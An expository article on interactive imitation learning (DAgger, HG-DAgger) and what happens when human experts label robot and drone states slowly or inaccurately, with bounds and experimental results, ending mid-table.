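# Interactive expert correction when humans cannot judge the states an AI reaches

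## How interactive correction works and what it asks of the expert

Imitation learning methods train a machine-learning system to act by copying an expert's decisions. Engineers use them where people can do a task well but cannot easily write down the rules they follow. Driving is the classic case. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, among the early successes. Its tiny neural network had a 30-by-32 grid of camera inputs, five hidden units and 30 steering outputs. It learned from recordings of a person driving and later steered a vehicle across North America.

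A state is the situation a system is in when it must choose an action, such as a camera image, a board position or an unfinished answer. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The learner is the system in training. The expert identifies the right action for a state, and may be a person, a controller, a search procedure or another model. A label is the action the expert gives as correct for one state.

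In behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, someone records an expert at work, and a standard learning algorithm fits a policy to the recorded pairs of state and action. Interactive imitation learning keeps the expert involved after that. The learner acts, and the expert then says what it should have done in each situation its actions led to. This often improves results a great deal, but the expert now has to answer questions about situations that a competent expert would rarely get into, and the method's mathematical guarantees hold only if those answers are right. That is a mild condition for a person steering a kart in a video game, but it may not hold at all when a person is correcting a system that moves faster than human reflexes or works on problems no human has solved.

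### Why copying recordings goes wrong

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the failure with a simulated car. A person drives around a track while a computer records each screen image and the steering angle at that moment. Linear regression then fits a rule that predicts the angle from the image. The resulting policy soon drives the car off the road.

The learner goes wrong because its errors change what it sees next. The usual explanations for a bad fit don't apply here, since a linear rule is good enough for this track, the error on held-out recordings is close to the error on the training recordings, and a much larger set of recordings doesn't help. Sooner or later the learner steers a little differently from the person, the car leaves the middle of the road, and the screen shows an image unlike most of the training images. The learner errs more often on unfamiliar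 images, so the car drifts further toward the edge, where the recordings contain almost no examples because the person rarely went there. Ordinary supervised learning (fitting a rule to examples with known answers) assumes that a prediction doesn't affect the next input, but a driving policy's predictions do so at every step. Researchers call the result compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on how bad it can get. Their bound needs four quantities. T is the number of steps in the task. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(policy) is the expected total cost when that policy is in control for all T steps. J(learner) and J(expert) are this total for the two parties. Finally, ε is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert reaches when acting alone.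 Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

One factor of T arises because the learner can depart from the expert at any of T steps, so the probability of at least one departure during the run is at most Tε. The other arises because, after a departure, the learner may incur the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, although one might hope for only 0.1 mistakes per run.

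In some problems, the expected number of mistakes does far exceed the naive estimate. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. During training it always gets the correct previous item, but in use it gets its own previous guess. For the same T and ε, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, which is nearly fifty times the naive estimate and about half the worst-case bound.

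For some tasks even T²ε is too optimistic, because it counts an error whenever the learner's action differs at all from the expert's. That makes sense for a button press, but a learner practically never reproduces a steering angle exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures the size of the error instead, and proves that the loss from cloning can then grow exponentially with T. The result covers systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and both the expert's and the learner's policies are smooth and predictable. More elaborate policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this growth, as can training on recordings spread widely enough over the possible states. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns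 from recordings alone avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Simchowitz and colleagues note, however, that when actions are discrete, such as choosing the words of a text, the right training objective can sometimes eliminate the extra error that comes with longer tasks. The risk from compounding error therefore depends on the task, and it looks worst for long tasks with continuous control.

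### DAgger step by step

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in the 2011 paper. In outline:

1. The expert performs the task, and a learning algorithm fits a first policy to the recordings.
2. The learner takes control and runs the task, while a computer stores every state it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action the learner should have taken there.
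4. The new pairs of state and label join all the earlier ones in a single dataset.
5. The learning algorithm fits a new policy to the whole dataset, and the procedure returns to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, N, the engineers keep whichever policy did best in validation. The labels in step 3 don't affect the run in progress. In Bagnell's driving example, the teacher gives a preferred steering angle, which the computer records but does not execute. The car keeps making its own mistakes, which is useful because they lead it to states the dataset has no labels for yet. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as deciding, in each state, whether they agree with the action and, if not, what the right one was.

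The one optional setting is the mixing parameter β. In round i, the system executes the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's action otherwise. In the first round β is normally 1, so the expert is in full control. After that it can drop straight to 0 or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. The reason to shrink it gradually is that early policies are poor and may spend most of a run in places a better policy would never visit. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds goes to zero. In one of the 2011 tests, on the game *Super Mario Bros.*, halving β each round took the character slightly further than dropping it at once (3,030 against 2,980 units of distance per stage). Ross and colleagues suspect that with β at 0 the early datasets filled up with near-identical pictures of Mario stuck in one spot. When β shrank by only a tenth each round,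 progress was much slower.

### The guarantee, and why recovery matters

The first half of DAgger's guarantee is that at least one of the N policies it produces will match the expert well on the states that policy itself reaches. This follows from a result in online learning, the study of algorithms that choose repeatedly and see the loss from each choice afterward. If an algorithm always picks the policy that would have done best on everything so far, then under suitable conditions its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. DAgger picks its policies this way, by fitting each one to all the data collected so far. Bagnell concludes that either the fitting problem becomes too hard, so that no available policy matches all the labels, or one of the policies imitates the expert well over the full run.

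The other half turns agreement into cost. It needs the recovery cost u, which is the most that one wrong action can add to total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. A kart that has drifted half a meter is back on its line within a few steps, so u is small. A car that has gone over a cliff pays for the rest of the run, and u is close to T. Now let ε be the probability that the learner and the expert choose differently, averaged over the learner's states, meaning those it reaches when it is in control. Theorem 2.2 of Ross and colleagues gives

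J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

The proof is short. Consider a series of mixed runs. In mixed run t, the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Mixed run 0 is then the expert alone, and mixed run T is the learner alone. The difference J(learner) − J(expert) equals the sum, over t from 1 to T, of the cost of mixed run t minus the cost of mixed run t − 1, because all the terms in between cancel. (Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.)

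Each of these differences is between the costs of mixed runs t and t − 1. In both runs, the learner acts before step t and the expert acts after it, so they differ only in who acts at step t. Both reach that step in one of the learner's states. If the learner's action there agrees with the expert's, the two runs have the same cost. If it doesn't, the expert takes over right after a wrong action, which by definition adds at most u to the cost. So each difference is at most u times the probability of disagreement at step t. These probabilities average ε over the T steps, so they add up to Tε, and the differences add up to at most uTε.

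For DAgger as a whole, the two halves combine into J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε plus a constant that does not grow with T, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, where ε is the error of the best available policy on the states from all rounds together. This bound assumes unlimited data in every round, and more rounds are needed when data is limited. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other physical systems, also cautions that the better bounds depend on the learning algorithm's properties and the loss it can achieve, and do not guarantee good performance from a finite dataset.

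In the cloning bound, ε is the error on the states the expert visits, but in the DAgger bound it is the error on the states the learner visits. The learner's states are often more varied, so the same algorithm may well have a larger ε on them.

The improvement over cloning comes entirely from replacing one factor of T with u. If mistakes are irreversible, u is about T and the bound is quadratic again. Kakade and Sun, in *Interactive Imitation Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, say that in this case DAgger is no better than cloning. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that without further assumptions, such as mistakes being reversible, no algorithm beats quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert during its own runs.

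How much interaction helps also depends on how one counts the expert's work. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) starts from earlier results showing that no method improves on cloning in general if the expert's effort is counted in complete runs. The paper instead counts single labels and proves that, by that measure, a variant of DAgger that uses just one label per round beats cloning, again if mistakes can be recovered from with little loss.

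### What the tests found

The 2011 tests used two different experts. In *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, the expert was a human who supplied the correct steering for each game image. The learner was a linear rule that updated the steering five times a second. The track floated in space, so a bad turn meant a fall. Cloning did not improve with more data, because the good laps were all similar and none showed how to recover near the edge. An earlier interactive method, which blends many policies at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

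In *Super Mario Bros.* the expert was a near-optimal planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it could simulate exactly what each button press would do. The learner had only features of the screen image and of its own recent actions. Policies cloned from the planner's recordings tended to get stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumps well before an obstacle and its recordings never show what to do when pressed against one. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner then labeled those states, and the policies learned to jump free.

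In a recent experiment on one robot task, DAgger's advantage over cloning depended more on where the labels came from than on how many there were. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) trained a policy to retrieve objects from a dense pile. Cloning on 26,373 labels from runs that the teacher controlled gave a success rate of 66.7%. With the same number of labels and the same amount of training, but with labels on the learner's own states, success rose to 87.8%. Cloning with all 111,555 labels of the full DAgger run reached 78.8%, against 90.7% for DAgger. Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round, and the later rounds added about two points each, which is within the margin of error.

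### What happens when the expert is wrong

All of this treats the expert's answer as right by definition. Theorem 2.2 measures how far the learner falls short of the expert, so if the expert gives bad answers in the states the learner reaches, a learner that copies them exactly has an ε of zero.

To see the damage, one can separate the expert's answer from the right action. Let η, the label error rate, be the share of the learner's states on which the expert's label differs from the right action, and let ε be the share on which the learner's action differs from the label. The learner can only act wrongly where it departs from the label or where the label itself is wrong. So the share of wrong actions is at most ε + η. Putting this into the telescoping argument gives

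J(learner) ≤ J(faultless expert) + uT(ε + η),

where the faultless expert always takes the right action and u is the recovery cost when such an expert takes over. (DAgger's additive constant applies as before.) This is an elementary consequence of Theorem 2.2 and not a published theorem.

An example shows how quickly η takes over. Take T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, and leave out the constant.

| | Bound on extra cost |
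|---|---|
| Cloning | 100² × 0.001 = 10 |
| DAgger, every label right | 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2 |
| DAgger, 1% of labels wrong | 2 × 100 × 0.011 = 2.2 |
| DAgger, 5% of labels wrong | 2 × 100 × 0.051 = 10.2 |

DAgger's guarantee is fifty times better than behavioral cloning's when every label is correct, but that advantage disappears once the fraction of wrong labels, η, reaches 0.049, or about one in twenty.

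These are worst-case guarantees, not measured performance, and a system can do far better. The comparison uses the same ε for both methods and assumes that the expert's labels are correct on the expert's own states. Without that assumption, cloning's bound would rise too. Under these assumptions, bad labels can cancel what DAgger gains from interaction, but they don't make its guarantee worse than cloning's, despite the 10.2. At ε = 0.001, the learner departs from its labels in at most one run in ten, and until it does, it stays on the expert's own states, where the labels are right. Only those runs can go wrong, and each can cost at most 100, so the extra cost cannot exceed 10 for DAgger either.

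The closest published result is a bound in *RLIF* (2023), a paper on learning from when a human chooses to intervene. It shows that the learner falls short of the best possible policy by at most the expert's own shortfall, plus a term for the learner's disagreement with the expert. The expert's shortfall measures how well the expert does when in control, so it can miss weakness in situations the expert normally avoids. A driver who never leaves the middle of the road has almost no shortfall but may not know how to handle a skid. If this driver is the expert in Theorem 2.2, that weakness appears in u, because taking over from a skid would go badly.

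An expert's random errors need not do lasting harm. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) studies experts who answer with random noise but whose most probable answer is right. A learner that can ask about individual states can learn from such an expert, whereas one that gets only recordings may need twice as many demonstrations for each additional step of the task. Random errors are therefore, if anything, a reason to use interaction. But interaction does not correct systematic errors. If the expert misreads every skid in the same way, each round of DAgger adds more labels with the same mistake. The learner fits those labels more closely, which lowers ε but not η. DAgger also directs its questions toward the situations the expert has practiced least.

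### Four demands in "label any state"

According to Kakade and Sun, the method's key assumption is that the learner can query the expert at any time and in any state during training. This assumption combines four requirements, and an expert can meet some without meeting the others.

The expert has to answer in time. The kart's steering changed five times a second, and a lap produced about 1,000 states to label. Twenty rounds at that pace take a little over an hour, which a person can manage. Judah, Fern and Dietterich, in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012), say that experts cannot practically demonstrate low-level control of several game characters at once in real time. They also think that DAgger and its relatives query human experts too aggressively. The demand is much weaker when engineers can freeze the state, as in a simulator or a text, because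 the expert can think for as long as necessary. When the state keeps moving, speed also affects the quality of the labels. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, in *HG-DAgger* (2018), expect people to label worse when they are not fully in control of the system.

The expert also has to see the parts of the state that matter for choosing an action. The Mario planner could do this better than any human player because it read the game's internal state directly. Kakade and Sun describe a similar arrangement for high-speed off-road driving. During training, expensive sensors on the car give a computed controller its accurate position, and the learner has to produce the same steering and throttle from cheap onboard sensors. An expert with information that the learner will lack in use is a privileged expert. The extra information reduces wrong labels, but if the right action depends on something the learner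 cannot see, no policy available to the learner will match the labels, and ε stays high. A person who watches a robot through a single camera may instead have less information about the state than the robot's own sensors provide.

The expert also has to know the right action. Someone with unlimited time and a complete view may still not know it, as when a reviewer reads a long argument in a field they never studied, so slower playback and better sensors don't help. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says human supervision of AI agents does not scale easily, partly because of speed and partly because the agent may work outside the reviewer's expertise. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI behavior that they could not judge correctly unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as reliable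 supervision, in the form of labels, rewards or critiques, that remains effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Many of the proposals, including amplification and debate, give the human judge help from other AI systems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), nobody has verified the alignment of those systems, and this is a core research gap.

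Finally, some action must still be able to help. Judah and colleagues give the example of a bicycle that has begun an unavoidable fall. No expert, however fast, well informed or skilled, can usefully say what the rider should do. They were concerned that if a learner chooses its questions without considering which states a competent rider would reach, it tends to ask about many hopeless states like this one, wasting hours of a human expert's time. Early rounds of DAgger can have a similar problem, which is one reason to use β to give the expert control some of the time.

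Once the bicycle has tipped too far to recover, a wrong label doesn't affect the bound, because every action leads to the same crash. The label matters most a moment earlier, when the right action would keep the bicycle upright and the wrong one would ruin the rest of the run. Failures of speed, sight or knowledge raise η, while a state like this raises u. If u is 100 instead of 2 in the example above, DAgger's bound is 10 even when every label is correct, the same as cloning's.

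## A forest drone and a tabletop robot labelled by people

The 2011 tests of DAgger took place in video games, where crashes did no physical damage. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov et al., 2012) used the method to train a real drone to fly between trees, with a human pilot supplying the labels.

### Labels for a flying drone

The drone was a Parrot ARDrone, a cheap 420-gram quadcopter with one forward-facing camera. It flew at a fixed height and forward speed, so the learner controlled only how fast the drone moved left or right. About ten times a second, a computer on the ground turned the camera image into a list of numbers describing edges, textures and apparent motion. The learner's command was a weighted sum of those numbers and a few others, such as its own recent commands.

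In the first round, the pilot flew the drone. Good pilots steer around trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to one side. A learner trained on them soon got closer to a tree in its path than the pilot ever had, and needed a hard turn that the recordings didn't contain. In later rounds, the learner flew the drone while the pilot moved a joystick to show what it should do. The computer recorded the joystick's position but didn't pass it on to the drone.

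Giving instructions this way was awkward because people flying a drone judge a turn by watching its effect, which the pilot could not do here. The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but not how sharply, and often steered too hard. Ross and colleagues warn that performance can fall quickly once the learner starts to copy such turns. They added a vertical line to the camera image that moved left or right with the joystick to show roughly where the drone would have gone, and the pilot's labels improved.

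The pilot also tended to react late. When the learner suddenly swung toward a nearby tree, the right label changed at once, but the pilot needed time to notice and move the joystick. The computer therefore paired each image with a command meant for an earlier one. To fix this, the team let the pilot label the flight afterward, from a recording played at a third of real speed.

Crashes remained a difficulty because DAgger calls for labels on all the states the learner reaches, which for a poor early policy include the moments before a collision. The pilot could take over or force an emergency landing, so the dataset covered only states in what the team calls a "safe" region. They argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as the learner can find a policy that stays inside that region. But if the final policy leaves the region, it will be in states that nobody labeled.

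The drone first flew indoors among plastic trees, at 0.35 meters per second. The pilot had to step in less often after each round, and after the third, the drone got through all 11 arrangements of obstacles without help. The team then trained and tested new controllers in two outdoor areas, again with three rounds each.

| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | one per 12 × 12 m | one per 3 × 3 m |
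| Forward speed | about 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Learner's average distance per failure | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| The same, leaving out failures from narrow view, branches and leaves | about 120 m | about 120 m |
| Pilot's own flying | over 220 m with no failure | about 80 m per failure |

The drone avoided more than 680 trees in 3.4 kilometers of flying, which is good evidence that a person can label a real robot's states well enough to be useful. It is weaker evidence that the labels helped more than extra demonstrations would have, because the team compared each round with earlier rounds and not with a policy trained on the same amount of ordinary flying.

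Many of the remaining failures were related to what the camera could see. In the park, 31.7% involved obstacles that were hard to make out, such as branches and leaves. The training data contained few of these, and the pilot couldn't distinguish them from the background either. Another 29.3% came from the camera's narrow view. Typically the drone turned to avoid one tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while turning away from the next.

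### What slow replay can and cannot repair

A late answer matters more when the drone is flying faster. *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, a 2021 study of 21 experienced pilots in a realistic simulator, found that their steering followed their eye movements by 220 milliseconds on average. The distance a drone covers before the pilot's command changes is its speed multiplied by that delay. Playing the recording at a third of real speed cuts the distance to a third.

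| Speed | Distance during the delay, live | Distance at one-third speed | Slowdown needed to keep it to 11 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.33 m | 0.11 m | 3 times |
| 5 m/s | 1.10 m | 0.37 m | 10 times |
| 10 m/s | 2.20 m | 0.73 m | 20 times |
| 20 m/s | 4.40 m | 1.47 m | 40 times |

At the forest drone's speed of 1.5 meters per second, the delay is a nuisance that slow replay nearly removes. At 10 meters per second, in a forest with a tree every three meters, the drone would be most of the way to the next tree before a live label arrived. Sufficiently slow replay can still help, but it takes proportionally more of the pilot's time. At a fortieth of real speed, ten minutes of flight take almost seven hours to label.

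These distances are probably too short for a pilot labeling someone else's flight. The racing pilots first looked at a gate about 1.5 seconds and 16 meters before they reached it, so they could plan their turns early enough to make up for the delay. They could do this because they knew where they were about to fly, whereas a labeling pilot doesn't know what the learner will do next.

Slower playback helps with timing but leaves most of the other problems. A branch that blends into the background in a 320-by-240-pixel image is just as hard to see at a third of the speed. The recorded drone doesn't respond to the joystick, so the pilot has only the sliding line as a rough guide to whether a turn was sharp enough. The pilot may also remember a tree that has just left the picture, but the learner relies mainly on the current image, which contains little to explain the pilot's label. Because the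 labeling happens after the flight, it can't prevent a crash during it, so somebody still has to watch live and be ready to take over at full speed.

### Ten people teach a robot to separate objects

The drone trial didn't measure how good the pilot's labels were. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) came closer to measuring this, and also compared labeling with plain demonstration.

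Their robot was an arm that could rotate at its base and extend or retract over a table. Four objects sat in a cluster on the table, and the task was to push at least one of them until its center was 10 centimeters or more from the others' centers. The learner was a deep neural network that used an overhead camera image to choose each small movement.

Ten Berkeley students taught the robot. They knew robotics but not the two training methods. Each practiced both ways of teaching and then gave 20 demonstrations by driving the arm with a game controller. Each then gave 40 more demonstrations and labeled 40 of the learner's attempts in two rounds of 20, with the order of the two tasks varying between participants. To label, they watched video at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved, with an overlay showing the size of the movement. This produced two policies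 per person, each trained on 60 runs, and the team tested each policy on 30 new arrangements.

Policies trained only on driving succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40%. The study is small, but the same people taught both kinds of policy with the same number of runs. They also had slow video and a picture of the command, two of the aids that had helped the drone's pilot.

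To find out why labeling did worse, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the participants to drive the arm through five more demonstrations and then reproduce their own commands in the labeling interface. If people could say what they would have done, the two sets of commands should have matched closely. The correlation was 0.60 for rotation but only 0.22 for extending and retracting the arm, so the labels for that movement account for about 5% of the variation in the driving commands.

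These figures measure consistency rather than label error, because a person's driving may also be wrong and the mouse and game controller are different devices. But the participants were labeling runs they had driven themselves. If their labels disagreed with their own driving on these familiar runs, their labels were probably no better on the learner's failed attempts.

The paper's second explanation is that recovery behavior is harder to learn. Someone who drives the arm well mostly moves it forward and from side to side. The learner's attempts often left the arm in places where it had to back up or change direction quickly, so the labels described a more complicated policy. The networks trained on labels fit their own held-out data less well, with an average error of 3.4 millimeters against 2.1 for arm extension, and 0.014 radians against 0.009 for rotation. But inconsistent labels would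 also raise these errors, so the measurements can't separate the two causes.

The same paper also reports a simulation in which a program replaced the human labeller. The program computed the best action for every square of 100 randomly generated grids, and the learner had to reach a goal square while avoiding penalties. DAgger beat cloning when the learner was a simple linear rule, but the two did equally well when it was a large decision tree that could represent the program's policy. They still did equally well when the team replaced labels with random ones 30% of the time, though both then needed more data. So random mistakes alone shouldn't produce a lasting gap between the methods, although they could have contributed to the gap seen with human labellers, given only 60 runs per policy.

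The grid results may also help explain why the drone did well. Its learner was linear, and the pilot had to give only one number at each moment.

Because of such difficulties, robotics researchers have often had the person take control of the robot instead. *RoboCopilot* (2025) uses this design and says that labeling a run afterward can be quite hard for a person, especially when the robot is handling objects. Slow video also rules out the mixing parameter β, since nobody can control a recording. This may not matter much, because according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constantly switching between the learner's actions and the expert's makes a system oscillate, which makes it hard for the expert to correct.

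### How DAgger can settle on the worse policy

Laskey and colleagues also prove that DAgger can fail even when every label is correct. In their example, a robot moves down a branching tree, choosing left or right three times. The learner has only two policies, "always left" and "always right".

The expert goes left at the top. After that, the correct choice is left on the left-hand side of the tree and right on the right-hand side. Suppose the only randomness is that when the robot chooses left at the top, it slips and ends up on the right-hand side a quarter of the time.

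"Always left" agrees with the expert at all three choices unless the robot slips, in which case it is wrong at the last two. It averages half a mistake per run. "Always right" makes exactly one mistake per run, at the top, so "always left" is the better policy.

The learner adopts whichever policy matches more of its labels. In cloning, three-quarters of the expert's runs are labelled left, left, left, and the rest are labelled left, right, right. With enough runs, the left labels will outnumber the right ones, and the learner will adopt the better policy.

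DAgger starts with a few expert runs and then switches to the learner's own. If, by bad luck, the robot slipped in more than three-quarters of those first runs, "right" labels outnumber "left" ones, and the learner's policy becomes "always go right". Every run it makes then goes down the right-hand side, where the expert correctly labels it left, right, right. Each run adds two labels that support the current policy and one that opposes it, so the policy never changes.

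The chance of starting out this way is one in four after a single expert run but less than one in a million after 20. The example therefore proves that the failure is possible but doesn't suggest it is common. The failure is also consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best available policy on the states it has collected. On the right-hand side of the tree, that policy is "always right". Laskey and colleagues compare the failure to a racing car taking a muddy track instead of the paved road. The expert objects once, at the fork, and then agrees with nearly everything the car does in the mud.

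The trap depends on a learner that can't represent the expert's labels. A policy that could check which side of the tree it was on would match every label. In a simulation where the learner had the same weakness, a single linear policy had to steer an object that became four times heavier in one part of the space. The expert's runs never entered that part, and cloning reached the expert's performance. DAgger's runs did enter it, and the learner failed because it had to fit one rule to two kinds of motion.

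### Whether to ask about the learner's states at all

If labeling is hard for people and can mislead a learner, engineers need to know when it is worth doing. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) divide imitation problems into three regimes, using a drone in a forest as their illustration.

In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, so cloning recovers it from enough recordings without asking the expert anything. In the hard regime, the learner can't represent the policy and also reaches states the expert never visits. Cloning can then do as badly as its worst-case bound allows, and only repeatedly questioning the expert prevents this.

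They call the case between these the Goldilocks regime. The learner still can't copy the expert perfectly, but the expert visits every state the learner does, even if only rarely. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's. If states close to a tree make up 10% of the learner's states and 1% of the expert's, C is at least 10. In this regime, cloning's extra cost is at most TCuε, or T²ε if that is smaller. With the earlier values of T = 100, u = 2 and ε = 0.001, a C of 10 gives a bound of 2, compared with 0.2 for DAgger and 10 for cloning in the worst case. If C is 50 or more, cloning's bound is 10.

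In this regime, a simulator can replace the expert's later answers. Engineers run the learner in the simulator to see which states it reaches, and give more weight to the recorded examples that resemble those states. If they estimate the weights exactly, the factor C disappears from the bound. But the recordings must include a correct action for every kind of trouble the learner gets into. The forest pilot's recordings probably didn't, since the learner came closer to trees than the pilot had.

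Spencer and colleagues also found that cloning from 25 expert runs came close to the expert's performance on nearly all of seven standard benchmarks. They conclude that most such benchmarks fall in the easy regime, so researchers can learn little from them about when interaction helps.

Engineers can also put recoveries into the recordings on purpose. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random disturbances to the expert's commands during a demonstration, so that the expert has to keep correcting small errors. The disturbances are adjusted to resemble the errors expected from the trained learner. Unlike the labelers, the person stays in control and sees the effect of every correction. When four people used the method to teach a robot to reach an object in clutter, the robot performed on average 62% better than with cloning. The method assumes that the disturbances don't change how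 the expert acts, which Laskey, Lee and colleagues acknowledge might not hold for people.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) posed a more basic challenge to interaction in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which means choosing the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Language models are usually trained this way.

Their argument looks at whole runs instead of single steps. Let p be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a run. Until the first disagreement they pass through the same states, so p is the same whichever of them is in control. The extra cost is at most Tp, and the older bound of T²ε comes from putting p at no more than Tε. Foster and colleagues show that p itself shrinks in proportion to the number of recorded runs, n, with no penalty for longer runs. For an expert who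 always acts the same way in the same state, their result is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + 8T log(2M/δ)/n,

where M is the number of policies the learner can choose from and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With a million policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 recorded runs keep the extra cost below 1% of the maximum, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

They also prove that no interactive method can improve on this linear growth in general, even if recovering from mistakes is easy. The expert in the proof answers questions about any state, and the answers are right by definition because the goal is to match that expert. The limit therefore applies even with a flawless labeler. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of runs needed may grow with the square of T, and interaction doesn't prevent that in general either.

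The result needs a learner that can represent the expert's policy and uses the same rule, or at least shared parameters, at every step. Most modern systems meet the second condition. The first is doubtful for the drone, whose linear controller could hardly reproduce a pilot's judgment. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) adds that the learner and the expert may not have the same actions available. Both the drone and the tabletop robot also took continuous commands, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this makes the exact agreement the proof relies on impossible.

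Foster and colleagues themselves built an example in which interaction helps a lot. The expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but correcting a wrong first action is simple. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while an interactive learner can ignore it and learn the correction.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turn this into a general result. Their learner needs to represent only the expert's value function, not its policy. The value function gives the total reward to expect after each possible action if the expert then takes over, and it can be much simpler than the policy. If passing a tree on the left is as good as passing it on the right, the two actions have equal values, but a learner that copies the pilot must still predict which side the pilot will choose. They prove that interaction with the expert lets such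 a learner learn efficiently, and that recordings alone don't suffice without stronger assumptions. In simulated control tasks, their method beat both cloning and DAgger, by the widest margins when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Here too the expert must answer questions about the learner's states, but it only has to name an action, not score one.

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* replies to Foster and colleagues. It accepts that the learner can represent a consistent expert, but counts the expert's work in single labels, where they count complete runs. Its bounds favor interaction as long as labeling one of the learner's states takes less than T/u times as much effort as recording a state and action. With T = 100 and u = 2, a label could take up to about 50 times as much effort, ignoring constant factors. In four simulated movement tasks with computed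 experts, the interactive method often needed only about half as many labels as cloning to perform as well.

The same paper describes a case where recordings of the expert and answers to the learner's questions work best together. An expert walks along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal, and occasionally strays onto a safe slope. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area, and a learner that doesn't know the way out stays there until the run ends. The expert never visits the rest area, so the recordings don't show how to leave it. A learner that relies on questions alone keeps falling off the cliff before it can ask about much else. If a modest set of recordings first teaches it to walk the edge safely, it needs only a few answers about the rest area, provided the expert knows the way out.

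This analysis accounts for the effort an expert spends on each label, but not for the risk that the label is wrong. A person who consistently misjudges some of the learner's states will keep doing so no matter how many labels the engineers collect.

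## A driver who takes over when the car goes wrong

The people who labeled the forest drone's flights and the tabletop robot's attempts had to say what they would do while something else was in control. HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) avoids this by adding labels to the dataset only while the expert is driving. Kelly and colleagues developed it in 2018 and tested it on a self-driving car. The learner drives until the expert judges that the car is in an unsafe state. The expert then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and returns control.

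Unlike someone labeling from video, the expert sees the effect of every command. But the expert now has to notice that a correction is needed soon enough to make it.

### The takeover rule

Let g(s) be 1 if the expert considers state s unsafe and 0 otherwise. The car then carries out

action(s) = g(s) × expert(s) + (1 − g(s)) × learner(o(s)),

where o(s) is the learner's observation, meaning the part of the state that its sensors pick up. Because g is always 0 or 1, either the expert or the learner has full control. Kelly and colleagues argue that DAgger's random switching between the two, set by β, makes the controls feel delayed and leads people to overcorrect.

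Round i adds these labels:

Dᵢ = {(o(s), expert(s)) : the car reached s in round i and g(s) = 1}.

As in DAgger, they join all the earlier labels, including D₀, the initial recordings of the expert driving alone.

The method also produces a warning signal. The learner is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each propose a steering angle and a speed. The networks tend to agree in situations that resemble their training data and to disagree elsewhere. If v₁ is the variance of their steering commands and v₂ the variance of their speed commands, then

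doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²).

A computer records the doubt each time the expert takes over, and the threshold for too much doubt is the average of the last quarter of these records. With 40 takeovers, that means the last ten, which come from policies close to the finished one. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the trained policy, but suggest that it could later trigger a switch to a more cautious controller.

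### The driving tests

The car had to weave along a two-lane, one-way road with a stationary car about every 30 meters, in a randomly chosen lane. All the policies were first trained by cloning on 10,000 labels. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger then each had five more rounds of about 2,000 labels, although HG-DAgger's last round was smaller because the driver seldom had to take over by then.

In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner took more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay in the controls spoiled the expert's labels. They also tested the policies on a real car, with a simulated road and simulated obstacles.

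| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
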